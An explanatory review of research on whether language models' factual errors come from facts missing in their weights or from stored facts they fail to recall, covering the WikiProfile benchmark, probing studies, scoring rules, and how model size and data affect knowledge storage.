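# Pre-training and post-training fixes for factual errors in language models

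## What are encoding and recall failures, and why might they need different fixes?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As it trains on an enormous collection of documents, its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, come to store many facts. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone, without a search engine or a supplied document, are its parametric knowledge. Closed-book questions are those the model must answer from this knowledge. Models still get many of these questions wrong, and a developer who wants fewer errors has to decide which part of the training to change.

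The right fix depends on why the model made the error. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. If a model names another band, its weights may lack the fact, because the training documents hardly mentioned it or because the model was too small to retain it. Or the weights may contain the fact, but the model may fail to recall it from this question. In that case, the same model may well answer "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis played their first gig. A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot separate the two cases, because the wrong answer looks the same in both.

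A language model encodes a fact when it stores the fact in its weights, and recalls it when it produces the stored fact in answer to a question in a new context. An error is an encoding failure if the model has not stored the fact, and a recall failure if it has stored the fact but does not produce it. Calderon and colleagues define encoding by behaviour, because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models and researchers still disagree about how to read a fact from them. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context that resembles its training text, such as an encyclopedia passage that stops just before the missing name. A fact that fails this test might still be in the weights in some form that no prompt has yet brought out.

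### How developers train a model

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. For a document with tokens x₁, …, x_T it minimises

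−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a sum that grows whenever the model gave the true continuation a low probability. Nothing in this formula refers to truth: as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the training text carries no labels for true and false statements. A sentence about Oasis and the Boardwalk teaches a fact only in the sense that it makes "Boardwalk" a likelier continuation of passages like that one. It is easy to see how such a fact could fail to come out when a question approaches it from the other end.

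Continued pre-training applies the same objective to an already pre-trained model, usually on a narrower corpus. Post-training covers everything that developers then do to the weights to shape how the model answers, and its three main methods optimise different things:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability, token by token, of the desired answers to example questions.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.
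- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model sample its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that SFT trains a model to imitate text one token at a time, whereas preference methods train it on whole responses and also show it what to avoid.

The details of this sequence are secret for most commercial models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it in full for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material. A long-text stage then used 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and RL. For the larger model, which has 32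 billion weights, the first three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

Researchers disagree about where pre-training ends and post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data, and they count midtraining as part of building the base model, the model as it stands before post-training. Lambert, however, lists midtraining as a post-training technique. Whether a study credits a gain in factual accuracy to "pre-training" or "post-training" may therefore depend on which phase the researchers assign such data to.

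The effect of post-training is easiest to see on a fact the model clearly stores. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Because the base model already recalled this common fact, post-training had no recall failure to fix and instead changed the form of the answer.

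### How a model draws an answer

A trained model answers a question one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Picking the most probable token at every step produces the greedy answer. The software can instead sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

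Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answering the Boardwalk question gives 35% probability to a wrong band, 20% to Oasis, and spreads the rest over other names. Greedy decoding always gives the wrong band, but a sampled answer is right one time in five on average. Researchers capture this difference with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the correct answer to a question has probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In this example, eight samples would include "Oasis" with a probability of 83%.

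A high pass@k shows that sampling can produce the correct answer, but it does not prove that the model stores the fact. For example, a model that has no information about a person's birthday and guesses uniformly among 365 dates has a 1/365 chance of being right on each draw, but about a 63% chance of being right at least once in 365 draws. Evidence of storage therefore requires a stricter criterion. Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers per question at temperature 1 and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

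In the invented example, a repair might be training that raises the probability of Oasis from 20% to 40%, which would correct the greedy answer without adding any fact to the weights. If Oasis started at practically zero, there would be no existing tendency to give that answer for training to strengthen.

### The hypothesis

The strict form of the hypothesis is that encoding failures need changes to pre-training, such as a larger model or data with wider coverage, and recall failures need changes to post-training. If true, this would be valuable because a developer could diagnose a model's errors and know which stage to spend money on.

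Calderon and colleagues give the clearest version of this claim, though theirs is not quite so strict. They write in their introduction that encoding failures "call for" pre-training interventions, while recall failures only "suggest" post-training ones. In their discussion, they add that changing the pre-training data might also close the gap between encoding and recall. Calderon and Yona (2026) are more tentative still in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for a general audience, where they write that recall failures "might also point to" post-training and to methods applied when the model answers. The strict form is still the one worth testing, since the softened form rules out very little.

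It is reasonable to expect pre-training to fix encoding failures and post-training to fix recall failures. RL can only reward answers that the model samples, so it can't make "Oasis" more probable if the model never produces it. Pre-training, with its trillions of tokens, is the obvious stage at which to add a missing fact. But the training objectives don't enforce this division. SFT uses the same kind of next-token objective as pre-training, so an example answer containing an unfamiliar fact can teach the model that fact much as a web page would. Pre-training also determines the wordings and order in which facts are presented, which may well affect how easily the model recalls them later. Experiments are needed to establish how far the division holds in practice.

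### Where the assumption about post-training came from

Calderon and colleagues cite three earlier works for the claim that post-training improves the use of stored knowledge. One is a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others of what happens when fine-tuning introduces new facts. The other two come from a 2023 debate, when many researchers thought post-training did little more than draw out what models had learned in pre-training.

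*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its best-known form. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a pre-trained model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without any RL. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the fine-tuned model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also generally preferred its responses to those of a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52 times as many examples. The researchers took these results as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that "alignment", their word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people.

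A thousand examples cannot teach a model much about the world, so the knowledge in its responses surely came from pre-training. The hypothesis about recall failures needs more evidence than that. Crowd workers said which response they preferred, but nobody measured how many closed-book questions the model answered correctly before and after fine-tuning, or how many facts it stored but failed to produce. The experiment supports the view that light post-training adds little knowledge, but it provides almost no evidence on whether post-training makes stored knowledge easier to recall.

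Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a post-trained model write an answer using greedy decoding, then checked how highly the corresponding base model ranked each token given the preceding text. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens whose ranking changed most were mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried facts, such as the name of a dog breed, mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

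These percentages are averages over all tokens, but a factual answer can depend on a single token. The same figures imply that 14.5% of tokens were the base model's second or third choice, which is where one would look for a stored fact that post-training had moved to first place. Lin and colleagues did not sort these tokens into corrected facts, new errors and harmless rewordings. Their method also gives the base model the opening that the post-trained model wrote, and they note that a suitable opening can elicit an answer without further training.

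The assumption no longer holds in its original form. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that the supporting experiments had mainly tested chat, where cosmetic changes help a lot, and had left open whether post-training can introduce new knowledge. Lambert thinks base models contain a great deal of untapped ability, but he still calls the hypothesis wrong. Developers can now train a base model with RL on mathematics problems, after which it produces long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a whole range of reasoning tests. He expects the view that post-training merely extracts existing ability to remain correct only for light recipes. His evidence concerns reasoning, though, and a model can improve a great deal at mathematics without learning new facts, such as where a band first played.

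Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to rescue the idea by making it precise. They measure how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well. If T is the task, δ the required score and θ the model's weights, then

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it has access to θ.

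Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they use the shortest programs they can find as an upper bound. These programs contain compressed training examples, small weight changes or prompts. Pre-trained models could reach strong performance, but sometimes only with programs gigabytes long. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level, so the ability was in some sense already present before post-training. These results suggest a parallel with encoding and recall, but the tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, none of which tests whether a model can produce a rare fact.

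### Four measures of reliability

Whether a fix works also depends on which outcomes are counted. A model can answer a closed-book question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. Factual reliability, or how far a user can depend on a model's factual statements, involves all three.

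Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. Model A attempts every question and gets 60 wrong, while model B abstains on 50 and gets 10 wrong. Their accuracy is the same, but 80% of the answers B gives are correct, compared with 40% of A's. The table compares them with two real models, using the figures OpenAI published for those models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

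| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | −20 |
| B (invented) | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% | +30 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46% | −4 |

The newer model was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Abstaining more often could account for the newer model's entire advantage, even if it stored no more facts and recalled them no better. Fixing an encoding or recall failure, by contrast, should produce an additional right answer.

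The remaining measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model attaches 70% confidence to its answers, about 70% of them are correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated but inaccurate, for example if it gets one question in ten right and attaches 10% confidence to every answer. OpenAI argues that calibration takes far less computation than accuracy, and that identifying its limits may even be easier for a small model than for a larger one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

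Published hallucination rates are not always comparable, because the term has more than one definition. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual questions from several professional fields, uses it for wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. By that definition, Grok 4 and GPT-5, both with an accuracy of 39%, had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, or roughly 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, also combines the outcomes in an index from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions. The ranking depends on the measure. On the company's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index score, at 54, and Gemini 4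 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

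## How can one tell the two failures apart, and which is more common?

To tell whether a model lacks a fact or merely fails to produce it, researchers have to test the fact in several ways, some much easier than others. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark for this purpose and presented it at ICML 2026. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each.

### How WikiProfile classifies a fact

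The researchers started from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Developers very probably train their models on Wikipedia, so these passages resemble the models' training data. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, marked names, dates and numbers in each passage, chose up to three that a reader could supply only by knowing the fact, and wrote questions about them. It then used Google Search to find questions with more than one defensible answer. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed this check. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts remained, and a manual check reduced the number to 2,150.

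Each fact links two things that the passage mentions one after the other. One fact, for instance, links the Scottish band Love and Money to Bobby Paterson, the bassist who formed it with three former members of another band. The ten questions about it are:

- a completion task, in which the model continues the passage from just before Paterson's name;
- a contextual question, which gives the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist;
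- two direct questions, which ask for the bassist without giving the passage, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday wording;
- two reverse questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band, again in both wordings;
- multiple-choice versions of the four direct and reverse questions, each with three plausible wrong options.

The completion task and the contextual question test encoding. Completion alone would be unreliable, because a post-trained model may continue the passage sensibly without naming the bassist. The direct and reverse questions test what Calderon and colleagues call knowledge.

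The model answers every question eight times. Gemini-2.5-Pro then compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", a label that covers abstentions and answers it cannot verify. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect),

so partial and "other" answers have no effect on it. A question passes if its grade is above 0.5. The model encodes a fact if at least one of the two encoding tasks passes, and knows it only if all four direct and reverse questions pass. If the model encodes a fact but does not know it, the result is a recall failure. If it does neither, the result is an encoding failure.

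Suppose, for example, that an invented passage names Ada Quill as the designer of Harrow Bridge, and that a model gives these answers:

| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or other | g(q) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | pass |
| Contextual question | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | pass |
| Direct, Wikipedia wording | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | pass |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | pass |
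| Reverse, Wikipedia wording | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 | pass |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | fail |

The model encodes this fact, since it passes both encoding tasks, but it does not count as knowing it, because the last grade is exactly 0.5 and has to be higher. WikiProfile therefore records a recall failure, even though the model answered correctly in 22 of its 32 attempts at the direct and reverse questions. One more correct answer to the last question would have changed the classification.

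Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without letting the model think first, because a model that reasons may work out an answer it does not store. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. The results below are from tests without thinking unless otherwise noted.

### Results for 13 models

The table gives percentages of all facts. Its last column shows how many of each model's failures were recall failures, calculated from the published results.

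| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled | Encoded but not recalled | Recall failures as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 93% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 24.0 | 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 31.1 | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 39.3 | 70% |
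| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 73% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 53% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 36% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 14% |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts but failed to recall 34% directly, while Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98% and failed to recall 26%. By WikiProfile's rules, GPT-5 had about seven recall failures for every encoding failure, and Gemini-3-Pro had more than thirteen.

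In small models, by contrast, encoding failures are more common than recall failures. In Gemma 3, a family of open Google models with between 1 billion and 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. (These figures leave out the half a per cent or so of unencoded facts that each model got right by thinking.) Encoding failures were more common at 1 billion and 4 billion weights, the two kinds were nearly level at 12 billion, and recall failures were clearly more common at 27 billion.

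The larger Gemma models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of what they stored. Among the facts each model stored, the share it recalled directly rose with model size, from 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%, even though the additional facts the larger models stored were probably more obscure. Calderon and colleagues instead conclude from the Gemma results that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily get better at recalling what it stores. Recall failures did rise as a share of all facts, from 14% in the smallest model to 40% in the two largest, but this was because the larger models had many more stored facts to recall.

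Within most of the models, a fact's obscurity affected recall more than encoding. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the rare ones, a gap of about 8 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 77.8% of the popular ones and 52.9% of the rare ones, a gap of 25 points. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. GPT-5 failed to encode 9% of the rare facts, and encoded but did not recall another 43%. Limited storage capacity, which earlier researchers usually blamed for errors on long-tail facts, therefore seems to be the smaller part of GPT-5's problem.

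GPT-5 failed to encode 9.3% of rare facts and 1.6% of popular ones, an almost sixfold difference. Among the facts it did encode, it failed to recall 47% of rare ones and 22% of popular ones, roughly a twofold difference. The encoding gap is smaller in percentage points mainly because GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts in both groups, so it doesn't show that rarity harms recall more than storage.

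### Recognising an answer without producing it

In the Oasis example, a model could name the band's first venue but not the band that first played there. Berglund and others (ICLR 2024) called this problem the reversal curse and concluded that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They were in effect diagnosing an encoding failure, in which the model never learned the reverse association.

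The same weakness appears on WikiProfile's reverse questions, where 12 of the 13 models did worse than on direct questions. For the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions 83% of the time and both reverse questions 74% of the time. In multiple choice, however, it passed 86% of the time for direct questions and 91% for reverse. Nine models did better on reverse questions in multiple choice, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues therefore regard the reversal curse as a recall problem, because they think a model that can pick out the right answer must already hold the association in both directions.

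They also checked whether their method had created the difference. The encoding tasks have the same answer as the direct questions, so looking only at encoded facts could favour the direct questions. But reverse questions were still substantially harder when the researchers included all facts and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

These checks establish that the difference is real, but the multiple-choice results have another possible explanation. Suppose a model has learned only to go from "Love and Money" to "Bobby Paterson". It may fail to answer when asked which band Paterson formed. But if the question offers "Love and Money" as an option, the model can start from the band, reach Paterson, and choose correctly without any association from Paterson to the band. A correct choice therefore shows that the model stores the connection in some form, but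 not that it stores it in both directions.

Whether this is a recall failure depends on what counts as a fact. If "Paterson formed Love and Money" is a single fact, the model stores it but fails to produce it when asked about it in the other direction. If each direction is a separate association, one may be missing from the weights. The difference matters to developers because training that makes existing answers more probable might not help if the reverse association is missing, whereas pre-training on text in reverse order might create it.

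### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules?

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if the model passes all four questions. This difference alone can create a gap between the number of facts encoded and the number known. Suppose a model passes each task or question 90% of the time, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It would pass at least one encoding task with probability 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and all four knowledge questions with probability 0.9⁴ = 66%. WikiProfile would then classify about a third of the facts as recall failures, even though the passage made no difference.

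Calderon and colleagues chose the two rules because one success in a helpful context is enough to show that a fact is stored, while a model that really knows the fact should be able to answer however someone asks. This is a reasonable standard for knowledge, but it means that "recall failure" includes inconsistency. The model with the invented bridge could generally produce the answer and was unreliable only on one wording of the reverse question.

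Answers to real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the illustration probably overstates the effect. If the model in the illustration missed exactly the same facts in every wording and direction, the all-four rule would not lower its score, and it would get 90% on both tests. The researchers ran 104 statistical comparisons between Wikipedia wording and everyday wording and found no significant differences, so neither wording is clearly harder on average. But a model can have the same average on both wordings and still miss different facts in each, which lowers its score under the all-four rule.

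If GPT-5's failures on direct and reverse questions were independent, it would pass all four questions for 0.83 × 0.74 = 61% of its encoded facts. In the published results, the actual share was about 65%. So the failures in the two directions overlap only slightly more than chance would predict, and GPT-5 can produce most of its supposedly lost facts in one of the two directions.

The next table shows how the number of recall failures changes under more lenient rules. All figures are percentages of all facts. The last two columns are approximate because they combine published rates.

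| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, but fails any of the four questions | Encoded, but fails either direct question | Encoded, but fails in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 34 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 30 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

WikiProfile's own rule gives the second column of figures. If only the direct questions count, GPT-5 still has more than three recall failures for every encoding failure. If a fact counts as lost only when the model fails in both directions, the ratio drops to about three to two, and for Gemini-3-Flash the two kinds of failure are roughly equal. Calderon and colleagues' breakdown of errors supports this, as failures in both directions made up only 15–30% of the total in the larger models. Recall is clearly the larger problem for someone who needs dependable answers to every form of a question, but there are far fewer stored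 facts that these models cannot dependably produce in either direction.

The popularity results do not settle the matter, because the scoring rules could produce a similar pattern. If a model passed any question about a popular fact 95% of the time and any question about a rare fact 85% of the time, again independently, the any-of-two rule would give encoding rates of 99.8% and 97.8%, a gap of 2 points. The all-four rule would give knowledge rates of 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. The popularity results do show that failures are not just random noise, because they are concentrated on facts that models have probably seen less often.

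Random noise also affects the classification. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each attempt at each of the six questions. With eight attempts, a question gets at least five correct answers only 59% of the time. WikiProfile would then classify the fact as encoded 84% of the time and as known 12% of the time, even though the model is more likely to be right than wrong on each question. By resampling their data, the researchers found that eight answers were enough to keep a task's overall pass rate stable to within half a percentage point. That makes the rates repeatable but does not remove a bias that affects every repetition in the same way.

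The best evidence against a mere scoring effect comes from a stricter threshold. Calderon and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.99, so that a question passed only if every gradable answer was correct. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. If they had been passing the encoding tasks by narrow majorities, many of those facts would no longer have counted as encoded. The models are evidently very consistent when given the passage, and much less so without it.

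Grading mistakes are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with Gemini-2.5-Pro on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Oddly, a model that abstains seven times and answers correctly once would receive a perfect grade. But fewer than 5% of answers were partial or "other", and three ways of handling them gave very similar results.

Badly written questions could also look like recall failures, so the researchers inspected 237 facts with at least one question that four strong models all failed, and removed 43 of the facts. They also examined 50 facts on which three of those models answered wrongly, and found only three errors.

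### Could the passage give the answer away?

The passage in an encoding task reminds a model of a stored fact, but it also narrows down the possible answers. If a passage places a company in Johannesburg, a model can fill in "South Africa" without knowing anything about the company. Calderon and colleagues used this example to tell Gemini-2.5-Pro which answers to avoid.

Their instructions were not always so strict. They gave "tennis player" as an excellent choice in a sentence that describes Liam Broady as a British professional. A model that had never heard of Broady could get this right by guessing a common sporting profession. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) left professions out of its experiment for this reason. The Broady sentence was only an example for the question writer, and later checks may have removed facts like it. But it shows how hard it is to judge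 in advance what a capable model can guess.

Calderon and colleagues dealt with guessing by filtering out unsuitable facts. They did not run the encoding tasks on passages a model cannot have seen, such as those about events after its training ended. The pass rate on those passages would have given an estimate of how often a model guesses correctly, to compare with the rate for older facts.

Some of their results suggest that guessing plays a limited part. Gemma3-1B was given the same passages as the other models but encoded only 14% of the facts, so the answers are usually not obvious from the text. However, a stronger model has more background knowledge and can make better guesses. Thinking recovered unrecalled facts much more often if the model had passed the encoding test, which also points away from guessing, but the same pattern could arise because some facts are easier in general.

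If a model guesses an answer from the passage but cannot give it without the passage, WikiProfile records an encoding failure as a recall failure. Under WikiProfile's rules, such guesses would have to be quite common to change the overall result. For GPT-5, they would have to make up about 15% of the facts it appeared to encode before the two failures became equally common. Under the most lenient rule in the table above, a little over 1% would be enough.

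The test could also err the other way, by missing facts that a model stores. This seems to happen rarely with facts the model can readily produce. Each model failed both encoding tasks but passed all four questions without thinking on fewer than 0.5% of the facts.

The choice of Wikipedia also limits the results. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to store, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. The high encoding rates of GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro partly reflect this choice. Even the least-viewed fifth of the pages were encyclopedia articles with an opening summary of at least 50 words. GPT-5 also made many errors on the specialist questions of AA-Omniscience, and WikiProfile does not measure how many of those were encoding failures. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of text.

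### Looking for facts in the model's internal states

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for a fact inside the model instead of relying on its answers. As a model reads text, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether these hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output probabilities do.

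They used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their roughly 1,700 test questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the correct answer from their dataset if the model had not produced it. Another model judged which of these answers were correct.

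They then scored every candidate in several ways. One score was the probability that the model would generate the candidate. Another was the probability the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether the candidate was correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to predict from the hidden state whether an answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions so that it would not learn the test answers themselves.

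For each scoring method, the researchers measured knowledge of a question as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1%, and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The candidates shown included two right and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three of them, so K was 3/8. K was 5/8 for the "True" score and 1 for the probe, which ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones.

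Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the K of the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge may vary a lot between models of similar size.

In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. In 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. For these questions, the hidden state appears to contain information that the model almost never turns into an answer.

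This result has the same weakness as WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, because the probe receives the correct answer as input. The model may be able to check "Volvo Buses" against what it stores about buses even if it could not produce that name from the question alone. The probe may also have learned general signs of a plausible answer. Its training examples paired correct greedy answers with wrong answers sampled at high temperature, and the two groups might differ in more than correctness. Still, the probe had to rank the right answer above all the model's wrong answers to the same question, including those the model was most likely to give, which is much harder than recognising that a single statement sounds true.

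The experiment also does not show that only a probe could have found these facts, because Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in one wording and without a source passage. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a suitable context might bring out some of this apparently hidden knowledge. WikiProfile also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and a full profile of a leading model costs about $500. The probe needs access to the weights, but it can pick up traces of a fact that the model does not produce.

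### Why repeated sampling is not enough

A simpler test is to ask a question many times and treat the fact as absent if the right answer never appears, but this can miss answers the model gives only rarely. If the model gives the right answer with a probability of 1 in 500, the chance of missing it in 128 independent samples is (499/500)¹²⁸, or about 77%. The chance is still about 14% with 1,000 samples, and getting it down to 5% would take roughly 1,500.

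A probability of 1 in 500 for the correct answer can be a sign of stored knowledge, depending on how many answers are plausible. There are only about 200 national capitals, so a model that named one at random would be right more often, about 1 time in 200. The author of an obscure book could have any of millions of names, so 1 in 500 is far above chance and suggests that the model has at least some relevant information.

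The opposite risk is that a model answers correctly by luck, as the birthday example showed. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the greedy answer was right for 21% of questions, while at least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44%. Choosing the most frequent answer raised accuracy only to 22%, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised it to 24%. The researchers note that some of the additional correct samples may have been guesses.

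WikiProfile is less likely than RL to miss a stored fact, because its source passages can make the answer much more probable, and eight samples may then be enough to reveal it. RL usually has no such passage, and if the answer has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in each sample, eight samples would miss it about 98% of the time.

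## How much does a larger model or more data add to what is stored?

As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights (usually called parameters), the share of WikiProfile facts it encoded rose from 14% to 76%, or about 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. A larger model has more weights in which to store facts, but size helps only with facts the model has had a chance to learn. Each time a fact appears in the training text, training shifts the weights slightly towards encoding it, while the rest of the text shifts them in other directions. A fact therefore usually has to appear many times before a model can reproduce it reliably.

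### Two bits per parameter

To find out how much a model can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. Each one gave a fictional person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A computer drew these details at random from lists of known length, so the researchers could calculate how much information each contained. Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits and one of 263 employers about 8. With the person's pronoun, and with the place of work fixed by the employer, a biography comes to

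log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits,

plus a few more for the name.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and saw each fact 1,000 times. The researchers calculated how many bits each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and details. The best models reached 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold about 3.8 million of these biographies. When the models saw each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

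Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model was 14 times smaller, and their figure for real text is a rough estimate from word counts. Unlike random facts, some real facts are partly predictable from others and so take less capacity to store, but real facts also come mixed with a lot of text that contains no useful facts.

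The researchers added seven tokens of junk text for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Raising the exposures to 1,000 removed most of this loss. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

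These results suggest that small models fail to encode facts for reasons other than lack of space. At 2 bits per parameter, Gemma3-12B would have room for 24 billion bits, yet it failed to encode 36% of the fairly prominent facts in WikiProfile. Its parameters also have to store grammar, code and many other things, but it seems at least as likely that the missing facts appeared too rarely in the training data relative to other text.

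### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had already found signs of this in real training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they searched several training collections for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

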